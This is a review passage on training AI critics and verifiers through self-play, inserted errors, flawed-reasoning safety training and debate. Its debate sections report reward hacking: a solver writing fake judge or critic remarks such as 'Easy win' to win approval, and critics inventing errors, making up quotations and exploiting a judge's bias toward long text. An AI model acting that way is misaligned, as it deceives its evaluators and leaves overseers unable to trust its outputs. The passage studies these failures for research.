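The critic's performance also depended on how the researchers used the game's results. They had the critic write four critiques of each wrong step. If some caught the error and others missed it, the researchers could train the critic on a right and a wrong critique of the same step. Because both critiques address the same problem and error, only the critique itself can account for the difference in reward. One round of the game raised the critic's ProcessBench score to 76.8% with these pairs, compared with 75.0% without them.

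For the second round, the researchers first had the updated generator play the updated critic. The generator won only 13.2% of the time. When they trained a critic on these games and those of the first round, its score fell from 76.8% to 72.0%. They then had the updated generator play the original critic, which it beat 32.5% of the time. Training the original critic on these games and the first round's produced the final score of 77.7%.

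Chen and colleagues suspect that the critic trained on the lopsided games overfitted, meaning that it learned the particular examples too closely. A lopsided game also supplies fewer pairs. If every step were equally hard and the critic missed each error 13.2% of the time, four critiques would include both a right and a wrong one for about 43% of steps. At 32.5%, they would do so for about 78%. (Real steps vary in difficulty, so both shares would be lower.)

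The same problem arises when the opponent is too strong. In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) have one model corrupt part of a chain of thought and then try to reach the right answer anyway. At first it almost never succeeds. Training compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. They solve this by also training the model to imitate short repairs that it wrote when given both the sound and the corrupted text.

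Other self-play methods also favor tasks of intermediate difficulty, as *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) notes. But the evidence from Self-Play Critic is a single comparison, and the two runs may have differed in more than the opponent. The successful run restarted from the original critic, while the paper doesn't say where the failed run started. If it continued from the updated critic, that critic trained on the first round's games twice, which alone could cause overfitting. The second round also improved the critic's score by only 0.9 points, and with 3,400 test steps, each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The drop to 72.0%, however, is much too large to be chance.

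### Later step-level games

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains a verifier in a similar game, but without a solver to test the errors. Its generator alters steps from the worked solutions in a mathematics dataset. A set of rules then compares each new step with the original. The wording must be similar but not identical, and algebraic and numerical checks must show that the mathematics has changed. This takes less computation than finishing the solution many times, and it can admit errors that leave the final answer intact. But the rules could label a valid step as wrong because it differs from the original.

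The generator earns 1 if its step is wrong and fools the verifier, 0 if the verifier catches the error and −1 if the step is still correct. Its errors became subtler as training went on. One problem involves a die with the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all the odd numbers double, and if it is even, all the even numbers halve. The task is to find the chance of a 2 on the second roll. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later it worked out both cases correctly, a chance of 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, but then gave them equal weight and got 1/4. The right answer is 2/9, because an even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one.

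Juneja and colleagues compared this verifier with one they trained from the same starting model on human-labeled natural errors. Each verifier guided a solver, GPT-OSS-20B, through questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The solver got 73.0% right with the game-trained verifier and 55.0% with the other. This is closer to the comparison missing from Self-Play Critic, but the researchers did not match the amount of training data. The second verifier also seems to have been a weak baseline, since the solver got 68.0% when it judged its own work without special training.

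The paper's summary figures should be read with caution. For the solver Gemma-3-27B, the paper reports that the game-trained verifier leads the best earlier trained verifier by an average of 12.6 points, but its largest lead on any of the five benchmarks is 6.4 points, and the plain average of the five leads is 1.9.

The researchers also checked the verifier directly against human labels on part of PRM800K, where it had higher precision and recall than the alternatives. However, it consistently accepted solutions that used a theorem where it didn't apply, such as the alternating series test on a series whose signs don't alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator had trouble producing errors of this kind, which would have given the verifier little chance to learn to catch them.

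One way around that limit is to use the solver's own mistakes. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) trains a solver together with a second model that learns to tell pieces of the solver's reasoning from pieces of reference solutions. This requires no deliberately inserted errors, but the second model could learn to recognize the solver's style instead of its mistakes.

Human labels remain a strong alternative. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), Rahman, Kim and colleagues had people mark the first mistake in long runs by AI agents doing programming and other computer work. Among six leading models, the best found that mistake in only 26.8% of the programming runs and 32.3% of the other runs. Scout, a verifier with 4 billion parameters, did better after training on the human labels. It didn't lean toward accepting or rejecting steps, and it also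 worked on scientific tasks, which its training hadn't included. Rahman and colleagues did not also train Scout on inserted mistakes for comparison.

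## Errors inserted into worked solutions, to teach models to recover

The critics and verifiers in the previous sections mostly checked text written by another model or a person. A model solving a problem alone also has to recover from its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning often teaches this without demonstrations, but requires a lot of computation. Several groups have tried to teach recovery more directly by inserting errors into the reasoning that a model learns from or continues.

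### A wrong sum and its correction

Teaching a model to recover from inserted errors has worked for self-driving cars. One driving model, trained only on examples of good driving, slowly drifted on the road until it straddled the lane boundary, because none of the examples showed how to get back to the center. Engineers fixed this by shifting the camera's position at random during training and teaching the model to steer back. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* describes an attempt by UC Berkeley researchers to apply the same idea to reasoning.

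The study used three small models (versions of Qwen2.5-Math, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters) and two tasks, four-digit multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku. For each model and task, it fine-tuned one copy on correct solutions only and another on a mixture in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four inserted errors.

One solution multiplies 1,234 by 5,678 one digit at a time and then adds up the results, starting with 9,872 + 86,380. Working from the right, the columns add up to 2, 15, 12, 16 and 9, including carried digits, so the total is 96,252. To insert an error, the researchers' program treats the last column as 10 instead of 9, which gives 106,252. The training text then has three steps in place of one:

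1. "Add 9872 + 86380 to get 106252."
2. "Ah! I made a mistake."
3. "Add 9872 + 86380 to get 96252."

After the correction, the solution continues from the right total. The researchers excluded the wrong step from the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text. The model could therefore read the error but was trained to write only the admission and the correction.

### Recovery from inserted and natural errors

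To test recovery, the researchers cut a solution off right after its first error and had the model continue. They counted the error as recognized if the model's next step was the admission, and as corrected if the step after that was right. The natural errors came from the copy of the model trained only on correct solutions.

The models learned to recognize inserted errors but were worse at recognizing natural ones. On Sudoku, Qwen recognized 94% of the inserted errors and 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma recognized 83% of the inserted errors and 20% of the natural ones, while Qwen recognized 100% and 78%. But Qwen corrected only 40% of the natural errors in multiplication, compared with 99% of the inserted ones. In a quarter of these failures, it repeated the original mistake.

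The training also improved the models' final answers only slightly. On multiplication, the copies trained with inserted errors gained less than 5 percentage points over the others. On Sudoku, Qwen and Llama gained about 10 points and Gemma did not improve.

The researchers modeled the inserted errors on mistakes they saw models make, which counts against the obvious explanation that the errors were unrealistic. They also checked the match on multiplication. For each model, they collected 100 solutions with a natural error and had their program generate 10,000 wrong versions of the same step. The model's error appeared among them, digit for digit, in 95% to 99% of cases. They report no such check for Sudoku, where Qwen's recognition fell furthest, so unrealistic errors could still partly explain the drop there.

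The researchers also considered whether checking was too hard. Checking a sum takes about as much work as doing it, so a model that gets the sum wrong may be no better at checking it. They therefore added Sudoku, where finding a move means searching the grid for a cell that can hold only one number, but checking a move means looking only at one cell and its neighbors. If difficult checking had been the main problem, recovery from natural errors should have been much better on Sudoku. Two of the models gained more accuracy there, but their recognition of natural errors still dropped sharply.

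### Why the practice didn't carry over

The researchers conclude that a model has to practice on the mistakes it tends to make, in the situations where it makes them. They suggest that this is why reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, has been much better at producing self-correction. They did not use reinforcement learning on their two tasks, so the study doesn't test this suggestion.

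The check behind the 95% figure tested whether the program could produce the error a model had made at a given step. In training, however, the program chose steps at random, and most were probably steps the model could do. (Qwen solved 92% of the multiplication problems after training on correct solutions alone.) This difference matters because a model can catch an error at a step it can do by noticing that the written total differs from the one it would have given. It can't catch a natural error this way, because the wrong total is the one it would have given.

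That would also explain why Qwen's output sometimes acknowledged a mistake and then repeated it. The researchers suggest that a model may calculate a step with one internal mechanism and check it with another, without having learned to use the check to correct the calculation. Sampling words more randomly didn't help much, so the wrong step seems to have remained the model's most likely output.

*The Validation Gap* (2025) offers some support for the idea of two mechanisms. Language models process text in a series of layers. The study found that they do simple arithmetic mainly in the higher layers but check written results in the lower and middle ones, before the calculated result is fully available. They mostly check whether the numbers in the solution match each other. When the researchers fed information from higher layers back into lower ones, the models became much better at detecting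 arithmetic errors.

A model may also fail to correct an error that it could have corrected. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) measured this by putting the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. Suppose a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time in the first case and 28% in the second. Its "blind spot" is then 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average for 14 open models, none of them trained to reason at length, was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, so these models often had the necessary knowledge but didn't use it.

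Natural errors were much harder to catch. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if a user had written them. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of these errors. They may not have known enough to correct many of the others, and practice at admitting mistakes is unlikely to help with those.

### Mistakes included from the start of training

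Training text rarely shows anyone making a mistake and immediately correcting it, because people usually delete their mistakes before publishing. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested the effect of including many such corrections in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from raw text. Their result was much more encouraging than the one from Berkeley.

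The researchers trained small models from scratch on word problems generated by a program. Each problem describes how quantities depend on each other, such as the numbers of film studios and backpacks in a school. The arithmetic is deliberately easy, so the difficulty lies in working out the quantities in the right order. The typical mistake is to start on a quantity too soon. For example, a model might try to find the number of daypacks in a film studio before it has worked out the number of studios, which the answer depends on.

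The inserted errors were false starts of this sort. Before each step, the program added one with a fixed probability, followed by a marker meaning "go back". It could then add another, so at a probability of 50% there was about one false start for every correct step. The pretrained models were all trained on the same amount of text, so those trained with errors were given fewer problems.

The table shows accuracy on problems that take 23 operations to solve, although the training problems took at most 15.

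| Training | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Correct solutions only | 78.3% |
| False starts from the beginning, at 20% | 88.3% |
| False starts from the beginning, at 50% | 94.5% |
| False starts at 20% added later, smallest add-on | 59.4% |
| False starts at 20% added later, largest add-on | 74.1% |
| False starts at 20% added later, all weights retrained | 88.6% |

The "add-on" rows refer to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that takes little compute because it trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. LoRA made these models worse. Excluding the errors from the loss helped, but no add-on trained at the 20% rate beat the original 78.3% on this test. Retraining all the weights worked, but it took as much text as the original pretraining. Ye and colleagues therefore recommend including errors and corrections in pretraining and advise against teaching correction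 by fine-tuning.

They also found that detecting errors is much easier to learn than correcting them. A very small addition to a model trained only on correct solutions could predict whether a quantity was ready to be calculated, with 99% accuracy averaged over all the quantities in a problem, most of which the model would never have got wrong. When the model had made a mistake, the prediction was right only about 60% of the time. Using the detector to make the model go back and retry the step raised accuracy on the hardest problems by only about two points.

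This makes the disagreement with the Berkeley study smaller than it looks, since both studies found a large gap between errors in general and a model's own errors. Recovery is also easier in the word problems, because the model can correct a false start by choosing a different quantity, while correcting a wrong sum means doing the same sum again and getting a different answer. The Berkeley researchers also started from already trained models and trained them further on about 40,000 solutions, which may have been too few.

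It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from recovery. The models trained with false starts at a 20% rate went back less than 0.3 times per problem on average. That could be enough to explain the additional problems they solved, but the training may also have taught them to make fewer mistakes in the first place.

In another experiment, Ye and colleagues took a later step from the correct solution and inserted its opening words as the false start. Such false starts are easy to make, but some are not mistakes, because the model could already have done the later step at that point. At a rate of 10%, accuracy on the same test still rose to 88.3%. The researchers suggest that this teaches the model not to skip steps. At a rate of 50%, however, accuracy fell to 54.7%.

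### Reinforcement learning from an unsafe opening

In both studies, the model learned to reproduce corrections that a program had written. A different approach is to write only the flawed beginning of a chain of thought, let the model write the rest, and reward it if the result is good.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, used this method to make models safer. They had noticed that the start of a chain of thought easily influences the rest. A 32-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek gave safe responses to 72% of a set of harmful requests, but only 35% when the researchers made it continue from the first 200 words of a less safe model's reasoning. Conversely, the less safe model went from 14% to 51% when it continued from the larger model's reasoning.

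Their training method, RECAP, works as follows:

1. For a harmful request, a model with weak safety training writes the beginning of a chain of thought that goes along with it. For a harmless request that might look suspicious, an overcautious model writes the beginning of a refusal.
2. The researchers put up to 500 words of this text at the start of the trained model's own reasoning, for about half of these requests.
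3. The model finishes the reasoning and responds.
4. The response earns a reward for being safe or helpful, as the request demands. Training adjusts only how the model continues, not the opening it was given.

The researchers inserted these errors into the model's reasoning, but other models had produced them naturally, so they fall somewhere between inserted and natural errors.

The training set had 5,000 prompts, of which 3,000 were mathematics problems without flawed openings. The table compares RECAP with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same prompts, both applied to an 8-billion-parameter model.

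| Test | Before training | Ordinary RL | RECAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe responses to harmful requests | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| The same requests with an unsafe opening | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Safe responses to disguised harmful requests | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| Helpful responses to harmless but suspicious-looking requests | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% |
| Competition mathematics | 81.0% | 82.2% | 83.6% |

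The third and fourth rows matter most here because those tests had no flawed openings. Training the model to recover from another model's bad reasoning made it behave better when it reasoned from scratch. It also became safer without refusing more harmless requests, which ordinary training had failed to achieve. With a 14-billion-parameter model, RECAP was again much better on disguised requests, but it only matched ordinary training on the first and fourth tests.

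Peng and colleagues also tested whether the openings had to be flawed. Training with safe openings for harmful requests made the model less safe than training with no openings. The model could earn the reward by following the opening, so it got little practice at reasoning safely. Giving every harmful request an unsafe opening was also worse than giving one to half of them, because the model never practiced starting its reasoning well.

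This is the clearest success in this section, but recovery may be easier in safety than in mathematics. A model can usually tell from the request whether helping would be harmful, even after a bad opening. It could therefore do well by learning to judge the request and distrust the reasoning, without finding the flaw in it. One result fits this explanation. When the researchers replaced the whole chain of thought with unsafe reasoning, leaving no room for the model to reason again, the 8-billion-parameter model still responded safely 98% of the time, compared with 70% after ordinary training.

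### The same method in mathematics

Peng and colleagues left mathematics as an open problem because it is harder to know which flawed reasoning would be useful to practice on. Amjith, Dusad and colleagues at MIT studied this problem on a small scale in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025), training Qwen3-4B on 500 competition problems. GPT-4o-mini wrote the flawed openings, each a single step with one inserted error, and Qwen3-4B earned a reward only if its final answer was correct.

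One opening gives the interior angle of a regular polygon with *n* sides as 180*n*/(*n* − 2) degrees, which inverts the fraction in the correct formula, 180(*n* − 2)/*n*. For the problem's seven-sided figure, this gives 252 degrees instead of about 129. A model that checked the result could tell it was wrong, because the interior angles of a regular polygon are always less than 180 degrees.

The researchers tested each model on 100 new problems without an opening and 100 with a flawed one.

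| Training | Correct without an opening | Correct with a flawed opening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31 | 20 |
| RL without flawed openings | 41 | 19 |
| RL with calculation errors | 37 | 21 |
| RL with reasoning errors | 38 | 23 |
| RL with both | 41 | 24 |

The abstract says that training on both kinds of error "substantially" outperformed ordinary training, by 24 to 19. With only 100 problems, this could easily be luck. The standard error of the difference between two proportions *p*₁ and *p*₂, each measured on *n* separate problems, is

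√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*].

For proportions of 0.24 and 0.19, each from a sample of 100, the standard error of the difference is 0.058, or about 6 percentage points. The observed difference of 5 points is less than one standard error, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to +16 points, so the true effect could be large, zero or slightly harmful.

Both models attempted the same problems, so comparing their results problem by problem could be more precise, but even the most favorable case would not be conclusive. In that case, the model trained on flawed openings would have solved all 19 problems that the other model solved, plus five more. If the two models were equally good, all five differences would still favor the same model one time in 16. By the formula above, the test would have needed about 540 problems for a 5-point difference to equal two standard errors.

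The study by Amjith and colleagues is too small to show whether inserted errors help in mathematics. They acknowledge that the error bars overlap too much for strong conclusions. The same caution applies to their comparison of error types, where the scores differ by two problems, and to the suggestion that ordinary training makes a model easier to mislead, which rests on a score of 19 instead of 20.

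### Starting from the model's own failures

There is better evidence that flawed openings can help in mathematics when the errors are natural. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) wanted to get more use out of problems a model had nearly mastered. Reinforcement learning gains little from these problems because nearly every attempt earns the same reward. The strength of the learning signal depends on √[*p*(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the chance of success. This value is about 0.1 when the model succeeds 99% of the time and 0.5 when it succeeds half the time.

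Researchers had a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model attempt each of 7,500 problems 128 times, then picked 2,147 that it had solved between 121 and 127 times. For each one, they cut off a failed attempt at the point from which the model would reach the right answer about half the time. They then trained the model to continue from these partial attempts.

Training on problems with flawed openings raised the model's average score on five mathematics tests from 40.6% to 44.5%. Training on the same problems without the openings gave 40.7%, and training on an equal number of new, harder problems gave 44.0%. The tests had no flawed openings, so the benefit carried over to ordinary problem solving, as it had with RECAP.

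The researchers also tested recovery directly, on problems that the models sometimes got wrong. When they made a model continue from the first 30% of a wrong solution, the original model's accuracy fell by 12.0 points and the trained model's by 6.5. But the trained model also benefited less from the first 30% of a correct solution, gaining 12.1 points compared with the original's 20.0. So the trained model was less affected by wrong openings partly because it relied less on any opening.

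Kim and colleagues did not try openings with inserted errors, so their success doesn't show that natural errors are better. Finding enough natural errors took 960,000 attempts because the model rarely failed. The openings also became less useful as the model improved. Further training on the same ones brought no gain, but a fresh set from the improved model raised the average to 45.0%.

### Errors that models correct without saying so

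Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, studied what happens inside a model when it processes an inserted error. They had GPT-5 write solution openings containing an arithmetic mistake, then gave these to three DeepSeek-R1 models and Qwen3-4B without training the models further.

In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted opening contains the error 3 + 4 = 6. The largest DeepSeek model continued from there in its chain of thought, calculating that Janet has 10 eggs left and earns $20. In its final response, it wrote that 3 + 4 = 7, so Janet sells nine eggs and earns $18, which is correct. It never mentioned the earlier mistake.

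On school mathematics problems, the DeepSeek models reached a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They openly corrected the error within the reasoning in fewer than 6% of cases, while Qwen3-4B did so in about 43%.

The models had not simply memorized the answers, because they also recovered on new problems with different names and numbers. Nor were they just solving the problem again from the original question, since they often recovered even when the researchers hid it. (The inserted opening still mentioned the three eggs and the four, so a model could redo the sum from that.)

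Natural errors were again harder to recover from. When the DeepSeek models reasoned without an inserted error and reached a wrong conclusion, the final answer was right in only about 7% to 11% of cases, according to the researchers' figures for the same school problems. The likely reason, which may also explain the Berkeley result, is that a problem a model gets wrong by itself is more likely to be one it can't do. When the error is an inserted wrong sum for 3 and 4, the models have the right answer available because they can easily do the addition.

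Phan and colleagues then searched for an internal sign of these silent corrections. They recorded each model's internal activity as it wrote a correct final answer, once after sound reasoning and once after corrupted reasoning, and averaged the difference over many problems. The words most closely associated with this difference included "Wait", "Nope" and "wrongly". Adding the averaged difference to Qwen3-4B's activity as it worked on problems with inserted errors raised accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, while subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%.

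The same adjustment helped models find natural errors in other models' solutions. On ProcessBench, the set of human-labeled solutions used to test Self-Play Critic, the adjusted models caught about 5% more of the flawed solutions. Qwen3-4B also rejected more of the correct ones, so part of the gain came from being stricter, but its combined score still rose.

The training improved the models' own problem solving much less when no error had been inserted. On 500 competition problems, the four models' scores changed by between −0.2 and +1.4 points. They already solved about 90% or more of these, which left little room to improve. But on the harder 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where they solved between 50% and 63%, no model gained more than one problem out of 30.

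## Debate training: a critic rewarded for winning, not for being right

In debate training, models argue in front of a judge, and the one that persuades the judge earns more reward. This produces flawed arguments without anyone inserting an error. If two debaters must defend different answers to a question, at least one is defending a wrong answer. A critic rewarded for getting a solution rejected can win against a correct solution only by misleading the judge. Unlike the sneaky prover in OpenAI's game, which had instructions to be wrong, a debater may write a convincing falsehood just because doing so earns reward.

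Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise models that know more than their supervisors. A judge who can't solve a problem may still settle a dispute about one step of it. If the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood, models trained to win should become more honest. Debate might also train good critics, since pointing out a real error should usually be more convincing than inventing one. So far, the evidence that debate improves the model that writes the solutions is stronger than the evidence that it improves the critic.

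### The first training studies

In early studies, debaters argued over questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Anthropic's Fall 2023 progress update on debate describes training a version of Claude 2 by reinforcement learning to argue for both the right and the wrong answer to each question. The judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, but the judge was also being trained, and stronger debaters did not clearly lead to more accurate verdicts. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) kept the judge fixed. Its accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as preference training made the debaters better at winning. A model trained instead to argue for an assigned answer without an opponent became more persuasive, but the judge became no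 more accurate.

The judge in the 2024 study probably benefited more from extra evidence than from criticism. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before training. Finding errors in each other's arguments did not seem to help, since the judge was right 77% of the time after reading debates and 75% of the time after reading two opposing arguments whose writers had not seen each other's work. It also did as well on single-round debates, which left no room for a reply.

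### Google DeepMind's solver, critic and judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used more capable models and harder problems in an experiment at Google DeepMind. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts serve as the reward. The researchers did not train the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A stronger model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both the solver and the critic, with a different prompt for each role. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge solved 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The stronger model started slightly below that but soon overtook it.

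A debate went as follows:

1. The solver thinks privately, then writes a solution.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, thinks privately, and writes a critique. The limit was 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads everything except the private thinking and decides whether the solver's final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
4. The solver earns *r*, the share of the eight votes in its favor, and the critic earns 1 − *r*. If six votes favor the solver, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. The critic loses some reward if it exceeds the word limit.
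5. Reinforcement learning updates the model using its results in both roles.

The baseline had no critic, so the judge read only the solution. For another comparison, the researchers dropped the judge and rewarded the solver for matching the true answer. Otherwise, they used the true answers only to measure results.

The critic's reward doesn't depend on whether its criticism is true. Suppose a solution is correct, and the solver will get all eight votes if the critic admits this. The critic then earns nothing by being honest, but earns 0.25 if it makes up an objection that sways two votes. When the solution is wrong, explaining the real error may be the surest way to win all eight votes. The reward therefore encourages the critic to look for real errors, but also to invent one if it finds none.

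### A slightly higher peak that lasted

The table gives the highest accuracy the solver reached on problems outside its training set.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Peak accuracy was 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% with a critic, and 77.3% with rewards for correct answers. The critic added 2.1 points, or about two more problems solved in every hundred. Rewarding correct answers added 4.7 points, so Kenton and colleagues say that debate recovered 45% of the gap.

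The 45% figure is rough because it is the ratio of two small differences. The 95% interval for debate's peak extends down to 73.7%, which would make the share only 23%. The interval is too narrow because the researchers treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. They pooled four debate runs, which had different word limits and prompts, and compared them with three baseline runs and a single run with true answers.

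The difference after the peak matters more. In the baseline, accuracy fell while the judge's reward kept rising, whereas with a critic, accuracy leveled off near its highest value. Developers would mainly use an AI judge on tasks for which they have no true answers, so they couldn't see when accuracy had peaked. The rising reward would encourage them to keep training while the model got worse. If accuracy levels off instead, stopping late does little harm.

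To see whether the solver was fooling the judge, the researchers compared the judge's verdicts with the true answers, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

*TP* and *FN* are the numbers of correct solutions the judge accepts and rejects, and *FP* and *TN* are the numbers of wrong solutions it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0.

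Suppose a solver gets 75 of 100 problems right, and the judge accepts 70 of the correct solutions and 10 of the wrong ones. Later the solver learns to sound more convincing, and the judge accepts 74 of the correct solutions and 22 of the wrong ones. The average reward rises from 0.80 to 0.96, although the solver is no better at mathematics. Meanwhile, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and whether the solutions are correct falls from 0.58 to 0.24. In the experiment, this correlation fell steadily in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer with a critic.

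The baseline solver learned the crude trick of adding remarks to its solutions in the voice of the judge or of "Bob", the critic's name in the prompts. It did this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training, and almost always by the 60% mark.

In one problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on top of a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters? The solver assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch, and counted 2⁷ = 128 possible sets of earlier letters left to type. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or may receive it after typing some of the others. Below its calculation, the solver added imaginary comments such as "Bob can't find flaws" and "Easy win", and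 the judge accepted 128.

The judge's written evaluations also became more superficial as the baseline run continued, shrinking from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the solver did not use these tricks, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem faulty. When the judge instead chose the better of two solutions without a critic, the solver learned to exploit it even faster than in the baseline.

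Skill at convincing the judge also carried over to new problems more fully than skill at mathematics. The gap between reward on training problems and reward on new ones was much smaller when an AI judge graded the answers than when they were checked against true answers. The researchers suggest that a judge has similar weaknesses on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, training against a judge could teach a model bad habits that carry over to many problems, even if those habits earn reward on only some of the training problems.

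### What the critic learned

In one debate late in training, the critic found a real error. The solver had to minimize an expression. It found a lower bound for one of the quantities in the expression, then assumed that the quantity could reach that bound. The critic pointed out that a cubic equation would then have only one real root, when the problem required three. The judge checked this and ruled against the solver.

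In another case, the solver correctly found the two values of *x* that make three logarithms a geometric sequence. The critic called the solution "incorrect and contradictory" for treating a first term of zero as a separate case. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

The critic generally pointed out steps that the solver had skipped or hadn't justified, or quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real. Quibbling sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. Its usual prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions, while an alternative prompt told it to make the strongest possible case against the solution. Training led to the same behavior with either prompt.

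Training with this reward overrode bad instructions to the solver more easily. In another test, Kenton and colleagues told the solver to hide a subtle error in its solution and give a wrong final answer. It obeyed at first, sometimes even mentioning the instruction in its solution. With training, it went back to solving the problems and reached about its usual peak accuracy. The researchers suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer.

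The critic has no honest way to win when a solution is correct. When researchers told it to mislead a deliberately weakened judge, it invented arithmetic errors, and training did not correct this. But the solver's accuracy improved about as much as with an ordinary critic.

Even with ordinary instructions, the critic bluffed when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its chain of thought and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. The critic routinely made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Its valid objections were mostly to copying mistakes. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable, and the solver became nearly as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and no reply. With the standard judge, a reply made no difference.

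The critic was most harmful in preliminary runs without a word limit. Its critiques grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge was biased toward longer text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. One would expect this, since a solver that loses whether its answer is right or wrong gets no reward for being right.

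Word limits prevented the collapse, but they may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. Even critiques written under these limits used bold type, capital letters and claims of "catastrophic" flaws. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, a critic will exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it. They also think the critic has an advantage because it can tailor its attack to a solution it has already seen.

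Brown-Cohen and Kenton partly defend letting the critic lie. They compare it to a defense attorney, who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. After training, developers would use only the solver's first answer, so a false objection does no direct harm if it leads to better solutions. Brown-Cohen and Kenton still consider the critic's misleading tactics one of the method's main weaknesses.

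The study therefore shows that debate can train a better solver, but not that the critic became better at finding errors. The critic won more often against a fixed version of the solver over roughly the first quarter of training, but it could have done so by becoming more persuasive. The researchers don't report what share of its objections were true, or what share of the solver's errors it caught, before and after training. They also didn't test it on errors outside the debates.

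### Rewarding the critic for the truth

Kenton and colleagues also tried using true labels to reward the critic, training two versions while keeping the solver fixed. They rewarded one for correctly classifying a solution as right or wrong, and the other when the judge reached the correct verdict after reading its critique. The second critic therefore had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones.

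The first version learned to classify solutions reasonably well, including on new problems. The second also improved, but the researchers call this kind of learning "possible but slow". They suggest the judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or the judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely.

The rules may also have made the critic's job harder. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and the VAIR solutions show that a solution with a wrong step can still reach the correct answer. Even after accepting that a step is wrong, the judge may still have to solve the problem to reach a verdict.

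Even the version that learned well may not have become better at criticism. It could earn its full reward without finding the faulty step, as DeepSeek's proof checker initially could, and the researchers did not examine its critiques.

### Does the critic need training at all?

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems, in which the solver also became more accurate but the judge became less reliable. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. When the critic had two turns, it learned to call the solution correct in the first and denounce it in the second, after the solver's last chance to reply. In both experiments, the solver improved while its critic learned to mislead. It's hard to say why the judge's reliability held up better in one than in the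 other, because they used different models, problems and length limits.

If the critic's main job is to stop the solver from fooling the judge, an untrained critic might be enough. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested this by selecting among a model's outputs instead of training it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in coding, visual logic and formal proof, then 50 critiques of each solution. To imitate a trained critic, the researchers drew ten critiques at random and kept the one that lowered the judge's rating of the solution the most. To imitate a trained solver, they favored the solutions that the judge rated highest after reading the critique.

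On the coding problems, choosing solutions by the judge's opinion alone lowered accuracy, which is reward hacking on a small scale. Adding an ordinary critique reversed this. Using the most damaging of ten critiques instead of a random one made almost no further difference on any of the three kinds of problem.

The DeepMind researchers found the opposite in preliminary runs, where a critic that did not train alongside the solver gave results no better than the baseline. Both findings could be right. Selection can only pick from solutions the model already writes, while reinforcement learning can discover new tricks over many updates, and a critic that isn't training too can't adapt to them.

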